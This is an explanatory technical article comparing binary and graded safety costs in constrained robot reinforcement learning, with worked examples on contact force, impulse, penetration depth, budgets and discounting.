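# Binary and graded safety costs in constrained robot learning

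## What are binary and graded safety costs?

A safety cost is a number that a training environment records at each time step to show how unsafe the robot's behaviour was. Constrained robot learning separates this number from the reward, which measures progress on the task, and trains the robot to earn as much reward as it can while its total cost stays under a limit. A binary cost, which many papers call an indicator cost, is 1 if a stated violation occurred during the step (for example, the arm touched a person or the contact force passed 50 newtons) and 0 otherwise. A graded cost grows with the size of the contact, so a hard blow receives a higher cost than a graze. The designer may measure that size as a force, an impulse or the depth to which one body has pressed into another.

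The safety cost is usually the learning algorithm's only information about danger. If two contacts get the same cost, the constraint does not steer the robot towards the milder one.

### Training under a budget

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that turns a robot's observations into actions, by trial and error: the robot acts, the environment returns a reward, and the algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a second number to the exchange. At each step $t$ the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and the designer sets a budget $d$, the most cost that an episode may run up on average. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, pose the problem like this:

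$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is an episode it produces, and $T$ is the last step. $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ denote the two expectations. The budget limits an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes go well over. Many papers discount the costs in this sum. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for example, multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that later costs count for less. A CMDP may also have several costs, each with its own budget.

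A Lagrangian method handles the constraint by putting a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the method looks for a policy and a multiplier that solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

When the policy's cost is over budget, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ makes the expression smaller, so the minimisation increases $\lambda$. When the cost is under budget, $\lambda$ moves back towards zero. In practice, the algorithm alternates small steps on the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) derive both updates in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. With a single cost, the loop runs as follows.

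1. Collect episodes. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores the reward and the cost of every step. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots.
2. Fit the cost critic. This is a network that learns to predict, from a given state, the discounted cost still to come, $V_c(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k c_{t+k}\mid s_t=s\big]$. A second critic does the same for reward.
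3. Update the policy. Any ordinary reinforcement learning method will do, applied to the combined signal $r_t-\lambda c_t$.
4. Update the multiplier, with $\hat J_c$ the average cost just measured and $\eta$ a step size: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$.

The critic matters because danger usually begins before any cost is recorded. An arm that swings too fast is dangerous several time steps before it hits anything, while the recorded cost is still 0. If the critic forecasts future cost well, the policy update can penalize the swing itself. The same $c_t$ supplies the critic's training targets, the penalty in the third step and the average in the fourth, so changing the cost formula changes all three.

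### Four ways to score a contact

Let $F$ be the contact force in newtons at a time step, with $F = 0$ when the robot touches nothing, and let $F_0$ be the threshold above which a contact counts as a violation. Of the two simplest binary costs, one is 1 for any contact ($F > 0$) and the other is 1 only when $F > F_0$; both are otherwise 0. The two simplest graded costs are the raw force $F$ and the excess force $\max(0, F - F_0)$.

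Suppose that a robot arm has a threshold of 50 N and a controller that runs at 20 steps per second. In episode A the arm presses against something at 60 N for 20 steps, which is one second. In episode B it strikes an object at 250 N for a single step, a twentieth of a second. In episode C it leans at 45 N, just under the threshold, for 100 steps, or five seconds. There is no other contact in any of them. Adding up the costs without discounting gives these totals:

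| Cost | Value at each step | Episode A | Episode B | Episode C | Costliest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 1 if $F>0$, else 0 | 20 | 1 | 100 | C, A, B |
| Force above threshold | 1 if $F>F_0$, else 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Raw force | $F$ | 1200 | 250 | 4500 | C, A, B |
| Excess force | $\max(0,\,F-F_0)$ | 200 | 200 | 0 | A and B level, then C |

Which episode ranks worst depends on whether the cost has a threshold, not on whether it is binary or graded. Any contact is binary and raw force is graded, but both rank the episodes in the same order, with the long, light lean (C) worst. Adding a threshold moves C to the bottom. Grading changes how the hard blow (B) compares with the sustained press (A). Without a threshold, B's cost is a twentieth of A's when the cost is binary and about a fifth when it is graded. With a threshold, B's binary cost is still a twentieth of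 A's, but its graded cost is level with A's.

None of the four makes the 250 N blow the costliest episode outright. Someone standing in front of the arm might well think that it should be. The excess-force cost comes closest, and even there a single step at 200 N over the limit weighs the same as 20 steps at 10 N over, because a sum of forces lets duration make up for size. (A cost that squares the excess would break the tie.)

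The right ranking depends on what the robot is for. The any-contact cost suits a mobile robot that should cross a warehouse without touching anything. An arm that has to grasp, push and wipe must make contact, so the same cost would penalize it for doing its task. Raw force has a similar problem, because it penalizes the firm grip that the task may need. In manipulation, the choice therefore tends to be between the two costs with a threshold, which differ greatly on episodes A and B.

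The difference directly affects training. With the threshold cost, a budget of 5, and a batch containing each of the three episodes once, the average cost is 21/3 = 7. This is 2 over budget, so a step size of 0.1 raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by 0.2. The next policy update penalizes every step above 50 N by $\lambda$, whether the force is 60 N or 250 N. Under the excess-force cost, the penalties at those two forces would be $10\lambda$ and $200\lambda$.

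### Why the cost stands apart from the reward

Ray and colleagues give two main reasons not to replace the constraint with a fixed penalty for unsafe contact, subtracted from the reward. First, nobody can work out the right penalty in advance. A designer may know the maximum number of steps the robot should spend in contact, but no formula converts this limit into a penalty weight, and the only way to check a weight is to train with it. If the weight is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed weight does not address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

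Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to guess penalty weights that work. They trained a simulated video-game-style character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and staying off lava and keeping its energy above empty 99% of the time each. Each requirement entered the reward as a penalty with its own weight, and they tried seven values for each weight. With the marker requirement alone, every weight satisfied it and many gave good performance. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and still did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 did. A Lagrangian method replaces this search by raising or lowering each penalty's weight, called a multiplier, until its requirement holds.

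Ray and colleagues also argue that safety costs can be reused across tasks. A cost for striking a human makes sense whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and a budget expresses that point directly.

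These are good reasons for having a separate cost, but they apply equally to a count of contacts and a sum of newtons. The penalties in Roy and colleagues' search were binary, so the failures there are evidence against fixed weights, but not evidence for or against grading. Ray and colleagues discuss a more relevant critique of constrained learning, which is that a person still has to write the cost function, and an error in it can produce an unsafe robot just as an error in the reward can. They reply that algorithms could learn costs from human data, as they already learn rewards. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether 60 N and 250 N should get the same cost.

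### How the binary cost became the default

The 2019 paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that gave the field its first common benchmark for constrained learning with continuous control. A robot (a simple point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker) has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box among obstacles that include circular hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. At every step, the environment returns a separate cost for each kind of obstacle under a constraint.

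By default, each cost is an indicator, equal to 1 if the robot has done the unsafe thing and 0 if not. The environment also returns an aggregate cost, which users can set to either the sum of the separate costs or a binary flag for whether any of them was above zero. A robot that stands in a hazard zone while touching a vase gets an aggregate cost of 2 with the sum and 1 with the flag. Because the separate costs are indicators, even the sum only counts how many kinds of unsafe behavior occurred at once and doesn't measure how hard the robot hit the vase.

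Ray and colleagues configured every environment in the benchmark with indicator costs, and their experiments used the binary aggregate with a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. On the 18 constrained environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard policy-update method, had an average excess over the budget that was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, but it earned only 24% of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recomputes its penalty at each update, earned 78% of the reward, but its excess was 59% of unconstrained PPO's. Results like these, all based on binary costs, shaped later opinion about which algorithms work.

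The paper gives a reason for separating cost from reward, but offers little support for the indicator except that it is the default. Part of the indicator's appeal is that it suits the measure Ray and colleagues recommend for safety during training, the average cost per step. They defend this measure because a lower value means fewer unsafe events, which is true when the cost is a count of those events. They also write that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. That seems a fair approximation for entering a marked zone on the floor, but it is much harder to accept for contact forces, since one step at 60 N and one at 250 N would then carry equal risk.

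Ji and colleagues, whose Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym, reproduce the code that makes the costs binary, a loop that replaces each separate cost above zero with 1. The comment above it reads "Optionally remove shaping from reward functions". Shaping means adding intermediate signals to make a task easier to learn, so the programmers seem to have regarded a graded cost as a training aid that could be removed without changing the real requirement. That view is mistaken if severity is part of the requirement, as it is for a robot that works near people.

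Two years later, Roy and colleagues made a fuller case for indicators and deliberately restricted their method to them. Their main argument is that a budget on an indicator is a limit on frequency, which a designer can choose without trial runs. They also worried that arbitrary cost functions could bring back the unforeseen behaviour common with hand-made rewards. An indicator is also easy to reverse. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer uses 1 minus the indicator, and the cost remains a penalty. Flipping the sign of an arbitrary cost instead turns the penalty into a bonus, and the agent may prolong an episode to collect more of it.

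He, Zhao and Liu (2023) wrote in *AutoCost* that recent approaches "usually adopt indicator cost functions", which output 0 or 1. In the same year, Ji and colleagues argued that this binary output loses information, because a robot that knocks a vase away fast should incur a different cost from one that nudges it. They also objected that a binary total does not show when several obstacles generate costs at the same moment.

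Safety-Gymnasium nevertheless follows its predecessor in making costs binary by default. An option in its *BaseTask* class makes every cost either 1 or 0 unless the user turns it off. The tasks that Ji and colleagues added are binary as well. In one, two robotic hands pass a ball between them, and the cost is 1 whenever a joint of the forefinger leaves the range from −10° to 10°. Their paper defines the cost for the running tasks in two ways. The main text gives it as the robot's speed, and the appendix as 1 when the speed exceeds a limit. The results fit the appendix, since unconstrained robots accumulated a cost of at most about 981 per episode, as they would if each step over the limit counted as 1 in an episode of the usual 1,000 steps. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the formula for speed to describe the cost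 in these tasks, and it counts Safety Gymnasium among the "widely-used" environments on which it tests.

Graded costs exist elsewhere. The *reward cost split* documentation for PowerZooJax, a suite of power-grid tasks, specifies costs in physical units, such as the megawatts by which a line is overloaded. In robotics and general-purpose tools, the binary convention can persist even where the software allows graded costs. The *Constrained Markov Decision Process (CMDP)* wrapper in MASA, a library for safe reinforcement learning, accepts any number as a cost but also logs a violation at every step where the cost is 0.5 or more. That cut-off is sensible for costs of zero or one. But if a user entered raw force in newtons, the wrapper would log a violation at all 100 steps of episode C, and the violation count would in effect be the any-contact cost again.

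Turning off the flattening in Safety-Gymnasium would not produce a force cost either. According to its *Geom* documentation, the cost of a hazard zone rises from zero at the edge of the circle to a maximum at the centre, while contact with a pillar has one fixed cost however hard the collision. The vases in Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* have a fixed cost for contact and two graded costs, proportional to how far the vase has moved and how fast it is moving. A vase's speed depends on its mass as well as on how hard the robot hit it, and a pillar has no speed-based cost because it cannot move.

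## What do force, impulse and penetration depth each measure?

A designer can grade the contact itself, rather than the speed of a vase afterwards, by its force, impulse or penetration depth. Force, in newtons (N), is the strength of the push at one moment. Impulse, in newton-seconds (N·s), is the force added up over the time it acts, $J=\int F\,dt$. Penetration depth, in metres, is how far one body has pressed or passed into another.

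If a robot hits the same object twice in the same place, the faster hit will usually produce higher force, impulse and penetration depth. When two hits differ in contact duration or material, one can score higher on one measure and lower on another.

### One collision, measured three ways

Suppose a 1 kg object moving at 1 m/s hits a surface and stops. It loses 1 kg·m/s of momentum, so the impulse is 1 N·s however quickly it stops, by the impulse-momentum theorem, which OpenStax's university physics textbook applies to collisions in *9.2 Impulse and Collisions*. The force depends on how long the stop takes. The average force is 1/0.005 = 200 N if the object stops in 5 ms, but 20 N if it stops in 50 ms. The UCF textbook's *Chapter 8 Linear Momentum and Collisions* gives the example of a tennis ball. A racquet changes the ball's momentum with a large, brief force, and gravity could produce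 the same change with a much smaller force acting for much longer.

The peak force is higher than the average because the force starts at zero and builds up. If we model the surface as a spring with stiffness $k$ and no damping, an object of mass $m$ that hits it at speed $v$ stops after $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{m/k}$ seconds, at a depth of $v\sqrt{m/k}$ and with a peak force of $v\sqrt{mk}$.

| Up to the moment it stops | Hard surface | Soft surface |
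|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 5 ms | 50 ms |
| Stiffness | 98,700 N/m | 987 N/m |
| Impulse | 1 N·s | 1 N·s |
| Average force | 200 N | 20 N |
| Peak force | 314 N | 31 N |
| Greatest depth | 3.2 mm | 32 mm |

The two collisions have the same impulse, but the hard one has ten times the force and the soft one has ten times the penetration depth. Training a robot on depth alone would therefore give it an incentive to hit concrete rather than a cushion.

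### Depth as a stand-in for force

Depth can still be used to estimate force with the spring law $F=kx$, where $x$ is the depth and $k$ is the stiffness. For a single material, force increases with depth. The estimate depends on the stiffness, so 1 mm of compression means 50 N at 50,000 N/m but 5 N at 5,000 N/m. Physics simulators often make a similar assumption, and *RoboPSer* (2026) describes a simple contact law in which force grows with both the depth and the speed of penetration.

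Sometimes the designer can choose the stiffness. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trains a robot to keep contact forces below a threshold, and models a work surface as a virtual plane that pushes back whenever the tip of the arm goes through it. The plane has a set stiffness and damping, so depth and speed determine the force exactly in the simulation, though a real table might push back with a different force.

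On a real robot the stiffness has to come from data. *TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for an arm that touches things along its whole length, for example when rolling a life-size manikin onto its side. Twenty-two force-sensing pads on the arm, called taxels (short for tactile pixels), measure the present force, but the planner has to compare movements that the arm has not made yet. For each pad already in contact, it predicts the force over the next eight steps of 25 ms as follows.

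1. Turn the measured force $f$ into a starting compression, $\delta_0=f/k$, up to a fixed maximum.
2. Work out from the arm's geometry how far the pad would move along the line of contact at each step. Call this $\Delta x_i$, positive when the pad moves away.
3. Update the compression: $\delta_i=\max(0,\ \delta_{i-1}-\Delta x_i)$.
4. Convert it back into a force, $F_i=k\,\delta_i$.

The planner then penalizes predicted forces above a safe limit. Madan and colleagues fitted the single stiffness $k$ offline. This introduces an error, which starting from the measured force reduces but does not eliminate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted stiffness is 5,000 N/m and a pad measures 20 N. The calculated starting compression is 4 mm, so moving 2 mm further in gives 6 mm and a predicted force of 30 N. If the pad is really pressing on something with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, those 2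 mm add 40 N instead of the predicted 10 N, and the true force is 60 N.

Forces are harder to estimate for contacts that have not begun, since there is no reading to start from. For these, a network predicts when each pad will touch something, and the spring law converts the movement after that moment into a force, so the estimate scales with $k$. Madan and colleagues preferred this to having the network predict forces directly, because such predictions can be noisy several steps ahead. Their choice seems reasonable for planning a fifth of a second at a time, but the same estimate would be too unreliable for a cost that must distinguish 60 N from 250 N across many materials.

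### Depth where there is no force

In some environments, depth is the only quantity available. The pillars in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a study of obstacle avoidance, have no collision body, so the tip of the arm can pass through one with zero contact force and still reach its goal. A collision there means that the tip is inside the pillar's outline and within its range of heights.

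*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for constrained learning, has both hazard zones that a robot can pass through and solid obstacles that block it. The cost of a cylindrical zone is proportional to $\max(0,\,1-d/r)$, where $d$ is the distance from the zone's centre and $r$ is its radius. One walking task squares this quantity for the foot deepest in the zone, so grazing the edge incurs a much lower cost than landing in the middle. Contact with a solid obstacle has a fixed cost. The benchmark thus grades the cost of zones, which exert no force, but not the cost of physical collisions, much as Safety-Gymnasium does with its zones and pillars.

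Dividing depth by the zone's radius also makes the same depth score lower in a larger zone. A robot 5 cm inside a zone scores 0.25 if the radius is 20 cm, but 0.1 if it is 50 cm. This makes sense if the centre of the zone is the dangerous part. If the boundary marks, say, the edge of a person's workspace, 5 cm should probably score the same in every zone.

The tolerable depth can also differ between parts of the robot. *COACT* (2026) prepares reference motions for a humanoid that carries objects together with a person. It lets the hands overlap slightly with the object because they are supposed to grip it. The legs must stay clear of the object apart from a small allowance, and the body has no allowance. *COACT* also applies a graded penalty to the body and legs when they get too close to the object, but not to the hands, because it would counteract the reward for making contact.

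### What changes with the control rate

When a cost is recorded at every time step, its total depends on how many steps there are. In episode A from the earlier example, the arm presses at 60 N for one second. At 20 controller steps per second, the raw forces add up to 1,200. At 100 steps per second, the same press would add up to 6,000. The binary cost has the same problem and would rise from 20 to 100.

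Multiplying each force by the duration of the step, $\Delta t$, removes the dependence:

$$J\approx\sum_t F_t\,\Delta t$$

The impulse is 60 N × 0.05 s × 20 steps = 60 N·s at the lower rate and 60 N × 0.01 s × 100 steps = 60 N·s at the higher one. Some software already scales rewards this way. For example, mjlab, a robot-learning library, multiplies them by the step duration by default. The same scaling would turn a force cost into an impulse and a binary cost into seconds in violation.

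Benchmarks do not always make this correction. Tomilin and colleagues use a budget of 25 for robots whose control steps last from 8 ms to 50 ms. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, that would allow 0.2 seconds of violation for the fastest controllers and 1.25 seconds for the slowest. Madan and colleagues report force violations as a number of time steps, which works for comparing methods on one robot at one rate but is of little use for comparing different systems.

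Scaling force readings by $\Delta t$ does not correct for contacts that occur between readings. Suppose that a controller with 50 ms steps reads the force only at the end of each step. It has a one in ten chance of catching a 5 ms contact. When it does, it records roughly 200 N × 0.05 s = 10 N·s for a collision whose true impulse was 1 N·s. Otherwise it records nothing. Every record is therefore wrong, although the average over many collisions is correct, and the controller misses the peak force nine times out of ten. A simulator can avoid this by summing the force, and storing its maximum, over the shorter physics steps inside each control step.

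### Why the long lean has the largest impulse

The three example episodes have these impulses:

- Episode A, the press: 60 N × 1 s = 60 N·s
- Episode B, the blow: 250 N × 0.05 s = 12.5 N·s
- Episode C, the lean: 45 N × 5 s = 225 N·s

Measured by impulse, the light lean is 18 times as bad as the hard blow. Impulse has no threshold and depends on time as much as force, so five seconds of moderate pressure outweighs a hard blow lasting a twentieth of a second. These impulses are the raw-force totals multiplied by 0.05, so the order is the same.

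The impulse of a force equals the change in an object's momentum only if no other force acts on the object. A free 5 kg box that received the 12.5 N·s of episode B would slide off at 2.5 m/s. Episode C has the gentlest contact but the largest impulse, 225 N·s. If the arm is leaning on a wall, the building holds the wall in place with an equal and opposite force, so the impulse mostly reflects how long the arm stayed there. A 1 kg tray presses on the gripper with 9.8 N, so carrying it safely for a minute produces an impulse of 588 N·s. Impulse is therefore a much better measure for collisions with objects that are free to move than for holding, wiping or leaning.

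### Which harm each quantity tracks

Whether an object breaks depends mainly on peak force. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pull objects out of a crowded cabinet. They call peak force the metric most likely to correspond to object damage. To find their force limits, they drove the robot into a plastic cup until it cracked and into a cardboard tea box until it buckled or tore, three times each. The largest forces averaged 26 N for the net force on the arm and 6 N for the strongest force at any one point on its tactile sensors.

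They then stated the limits as impulses to limit the momentum passed to the surroundings. They multiplied both forces by 0.8 seconds, the robot's reaction time, and got 20.8 and 4.8 N·s. The conversion is reasonable for slow pushing inside a cabinet. But a limit of 4.8 N·s would also permit 96 N for 50 ms, which is sixteen times the original force limit and might break a cup that cracks under a slow push.

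Peak force isn't the whole story of breakage either, because some objects stand up to a knock better than to a squeeze. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, a simulation benchmark for household robots, give the example of a paper cup, which crumples more easily in a tight grip than in a fall. Their damage model splits the contact force on an object into a part along the object's acceleration, $F_\parallel$, which stands for impacts, and a part at right angles to it, $F_\perp$, which stands for sustained loads. The damage at each physics step is

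$$D=\Lambda\,\max(0,\ \alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-E)$$

where $E$ is the load that the object can bear, $\Lambda$ is how quickly it deteriorates beyond that, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its sensitivity to impacts and to sustained loads. A fragile object gets a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$. This is an excess-force cost with settings for each object, and Balaji and colleagues show that it fits into a CMDP as the cost. The formula has no factor for the step duration, so halving the physics step would roughly double the damage from a steady squeeze unless the user also halved $\Lambda$.

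Impulse is the better guide to harm from being pushed, such as a bottle sliding off a shelf or a person losing their balance. Penetration depth measures how far the robot has intruded into a space it should stay out of, even if nothing there can break. None of these measures is enough on its own to assess injury to people, because its severity depends on the joint dynamics of robot and person, the properties of the tissue and the conditions of the contact, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026). *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends limiting force, its rate of change and its impulse together, with separate limits for fragile surfaces and no-touch zones.

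### A binary cost needs a measurement too

A binary cost still requires choosing a quantity to measure, because a threshold on that quantity determines when the cost changes from 0 to 1. In *ContactRL* (2025), which trains a robot for tasks that involve touching a person, a violation is a contact above 50 N. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) points out that a looser force limit in the evaluation can make a fixed policy seem to comply more often.

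Even the any-contact cost has a force threshold on real hardware. Madan and colleagues count a pad as in contact only when the force exceeds 2 N. Brouwer and colleagues could distinguish contact from noise at about 0.5 N with tactile sensors, but only at about 3.3 N with force estimates from the arm's joints.

Safety rules often depend on duration as well. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) stops a trial and marks it as failed when three consecutive force readings exceed 30 N, a rule meant to ignore spikes from sensor noise. At 20 readings per second, episode B would pass because its 250 N blow produces only one reading. At 1,000 readings per second, the same blow would produce 50 readings and the episode would fail. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated robots to generate training demonstrations and filters them by both the magnitude and the duration of contact. Depending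 on its limits, such a filter could reject episode B for its peak force and episode C for its duration.

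## What does a safety budget mean under each kind of cost?

The designer's choice of measure and threshold determines the cost of each time step, and the budget $d$ limits the expected total cost over an episode. With a binary cost, the total is the number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 10 allows an average of at most 10 unsafe steps per episode. With a force cost, the total is in newtons, so the same budget limits the expected sum of the force costs to 10 newtons.

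### Binary costs: a limit on how often

Let $N$ be the number of steps in an episode on which the robot violates the limit. Each violation adds 1 to a binary cost, so the constraint is $\mathbb{E}[N]\le d$. Dividing $d$ by the number of steps in an episode gives the maximum allowed probability that a randomly chosen step is a violation. Ray and colleagues allow an average of 25 violations per 1,000-step episode, so this maximum is 0.025.

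A policy could use up that budget with 25 violating steps in every episode, or with violations at every step of one episode in 40 and none in the other 39. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object that such a constraint can allow a violation in every episode, and that even one collision is unacceptable in autonomous driving.

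A much smaller budget does limit the chance of any violation at all. Since $N$ is a whole number, it is at least 1 in every episode that contains a violation, so the average of $N$ cannot be lower than the share of such episodes:

$$P(N\ge 1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[N]\ \le\ d$$

A budget of 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation, but a budget of 25 gives a bound of 2,500%, which doesn't limit how many episodes can contain one.

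Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, use this relation to train policies that stay safe for a whole episode with a chosen probability. To keep the chance of a violation below 5% over 500 steps, they would allow violations on an average of one step in 10,000 (0.05/500). They distinguish this from the weaker requirement that each step, taken alone, be safe with 95% probability. If the steps were independent, a robot that only just met the weaker requirement would almost certainly violate the limit within 500 steps.

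The bound works in only one direction. If a robot presses too hard in 5% of its episodes, for 20 steps each time as in episode A, the chance of a violation is 5%, but the expected count is 1, twenty times the budget of 0.05. To meet the budget, the robot could press too hard in only one episode in 400. A robot whose violations are single-step blows, as in episode B, could have one every 20 episodes. The binary budget is thus much stricter about long contacts than the designer may have intended, and a higher control rate makes it stricter still.

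Chen and colleagues calculate how much this strictness can reduce reward. For a policy flexible enough to represent any behaviour, the loss is at most about $\lambda^*\delta$ in long episodes, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a violation and $\lambda^*$ is the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. The loss is small if the constraint is easy to meet, because the multiplier is then small. They also give a formula for the gradient of the violation probability, so an algorithm can train on that probability directly.

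A simpler remedy is to count only the first violation, for instance by ending the episode when it occurs. $N$ is then 0 or 1, and its average equals the chance of a violation.

### What discounting does to the guarantee

The argument so far weights every step equally, but discounting gives later steps less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a violation on the first step counts as 1, a violation a hundred steps later as 0.37, and a violation on the last of 500 steps as 0.0066.

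A robot that violates the limit only on the last step of every episode therefore has a discounted cost of 0.0066, well within a budget of 0.05. It could violate the limit on the last seven steps of every episode and still be within budget. Late violations are realistic, since an arm that carries an object and sets it down may well make its hardest contact at the end.

The bound can be repaired. No step up to $T$ has a weight below $\gamma^T$, so the discounted cost is at least $\gamma^T$ times the chance of a violation, which gives

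$$P(N\ge 1)\ \le\ \frac{d}{\gamma^{T}}$$

For a budget of 0.05 and the 500-step episode, the right-hand side is about 7.5, or 750%. Paternain and colleagues restore the guarantee by shrinking the budget to $\delta\gamma^T$, which here is 0.00033. That budget severely limits early violations, allowing one on the first step in only about one episode in 3,000. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on a method for humanoid and aerial robots, derives the same correction as a per-step allowance, which in this example would fall from one step in 10,000 to about one in 300,000.

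Moving the discount closer to 1 is less drastic. At 0.9999, the last of 500 steps still has a weight of 0.95, so an uncorrected budget of 0.05 limits the chance of a violation to 5.3%.

A discounted budget has an exact meaning, because Paternain and colleagues show that discounting is equivalent to ending the episode at a random time. With a discount of 0.99, the run would last 100 steps on average, or five seconds at 20 steps per second. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), the robot can enter the costly unsafe state only once, so the discounted cost is the probability that it has become unsafe by the random end. A budget of 0.05 would permit a 5% chance of a violation in a run averaging five seconds, although the actual episode lasts 25 seconds.

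Discounting changes what the budget means only if the algorithm compares the budget with a discounted total. In the Lagrangian loop described earlier, the cost critic discounts, but the multiplier is updated using the average undiscounted episode total, so the budget still limits undiscounted cost. *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, instead limits a discounted sum of binary violations and describes this as similar to chance-constrained optimisation, which limits the probability of a violation. The resemblance is close for early violations but weak for late ones, because discounting gives them less weight.

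### Graded costs: a limit on the total

Let $X$ be the total excess force in an episode, with a budget of 10 N on its average. Some episodes will have a total of at least $a$. They contribute at least $a$ times their share to the average, and the remaining episodes cannot contribute less than zero. This gives Markov's inequality:

$$a\,P(X\ge a)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[X]\ \le\ d\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(X\ge a)\ \le\ \frac{d}{a}$$

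Setting $a$ to 200 N shows that at most 5% of episodes can have a total excess of 200 N or more. The bound for binary costs is the same inequality with $a=1$.

Episodes A and B each have a total excess of 200 N, so the budget allows either of them once in 20 episodes if the robot otherwise stays under the threshold. It also allows a total excess of 1,000 N in 1% of episodes, because 1% of 1,000 N is 10 N, and a single step at 1,050 N could produce that total. It even allows 10,000 N in one episode in a thousand. The average alone gives no sharper bound, so ruling out such episodes requires a constraint on the worst outcomes.

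At the other extreme, the robot could exceed the threshold by 1 N for ten steps in every episode, because the graded budget does not limit how often violations happen. A binary budget does limit that, but not how large the violations are.

The two kinds of budget become comparable if the contact force has a known maximum. Suppose the force cannot exceed 250 N, which is 200 N above the threshold. A binary budget of 0.05 violating steps then limits the expected excess to 0.05 × 200 = 10 N. Without a maximum, this conversion is impossible, and collision forces may be much higher than those the motors can produce in a steady push.

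Discounting weakens a graded budget just as it weakens a binary one. An excess of 1,000 N on the last of 500 steps has a discounted cost of 6.6 N, so the robot could strike that hard at the end of every episode and still meet a discounted budget of 10 N.

### Both kinds of budget on a walking robot

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses binary and graded costs together to train walking policies for six four-legged robots and one biped. It replaces most of the reward terms that engineers usually tune by hand, often ten or more, with constraints, and uses three reward terms and eleven constraints in total.

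Their *probabilistic constraints* use binary costs. The designer defines a set of acceptable situations, and the cost is 0 inside the set and 1 outside it. The limit $D$ is the permitted probability of being outside. Kim and colleagues note that $D=0$ would allow no violations, which is hard to achieve with a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, so they usually set $D$ to 0.025.

Their *average constraints* use graded costs. The cost is a physical variable, such as the sliding speed of a foot, and $D$ is its highest permitted mean.

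The training algorithm works with discounted totals, so Kim and colleagues convert both kinds of limit with

$$d=\frac{D}{1-\gamma}$$

The weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99 the sum is 100, so a limit of 0.025 per step becomes a budget of 2.5. The converted budget limits a weighted average in which early steps count most. This should matter little for walking, since one stride is much like the next. It would matter more for an arm that makes contact only at the end of its task.

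Kim and colleagues used a probabilistic constraint when a requirement should hold at every step or was easier to express as a probability. They used an average constraint for all other requirements. The table gives the limits and simulation results for Raibo, one of the four-legged robots.

| Constraint | Type | Cost at each step | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Probabilistic | Share of joints outside their range | 0.025 | 0.015 |
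| Joint velocity | Probabilistic | Share of joints outside their range | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Joint torque | Probabilistic | Share of joints outside their range | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Body contact | Probabilistic | 1 if any part except a foot makes contact | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Centre of mass | Probabilistic | 1 if the body's height or tilt is out of range | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Gait pattern | Probabilistic | Share of feet out of step with the planned gait | 0.25 | 0.16 |
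| Unwanted body motion | Average | Mean of vertical speed and two turning rates | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Foot slip | Average | Mean sliding speed at the contact points | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Foot clearance | Average | Height of the feet at the top of the swing | At least 0.07 m | 0.11 m |
| Foot height | Average | Height of the highest foot | At most 0.11 m | 0.09 m |
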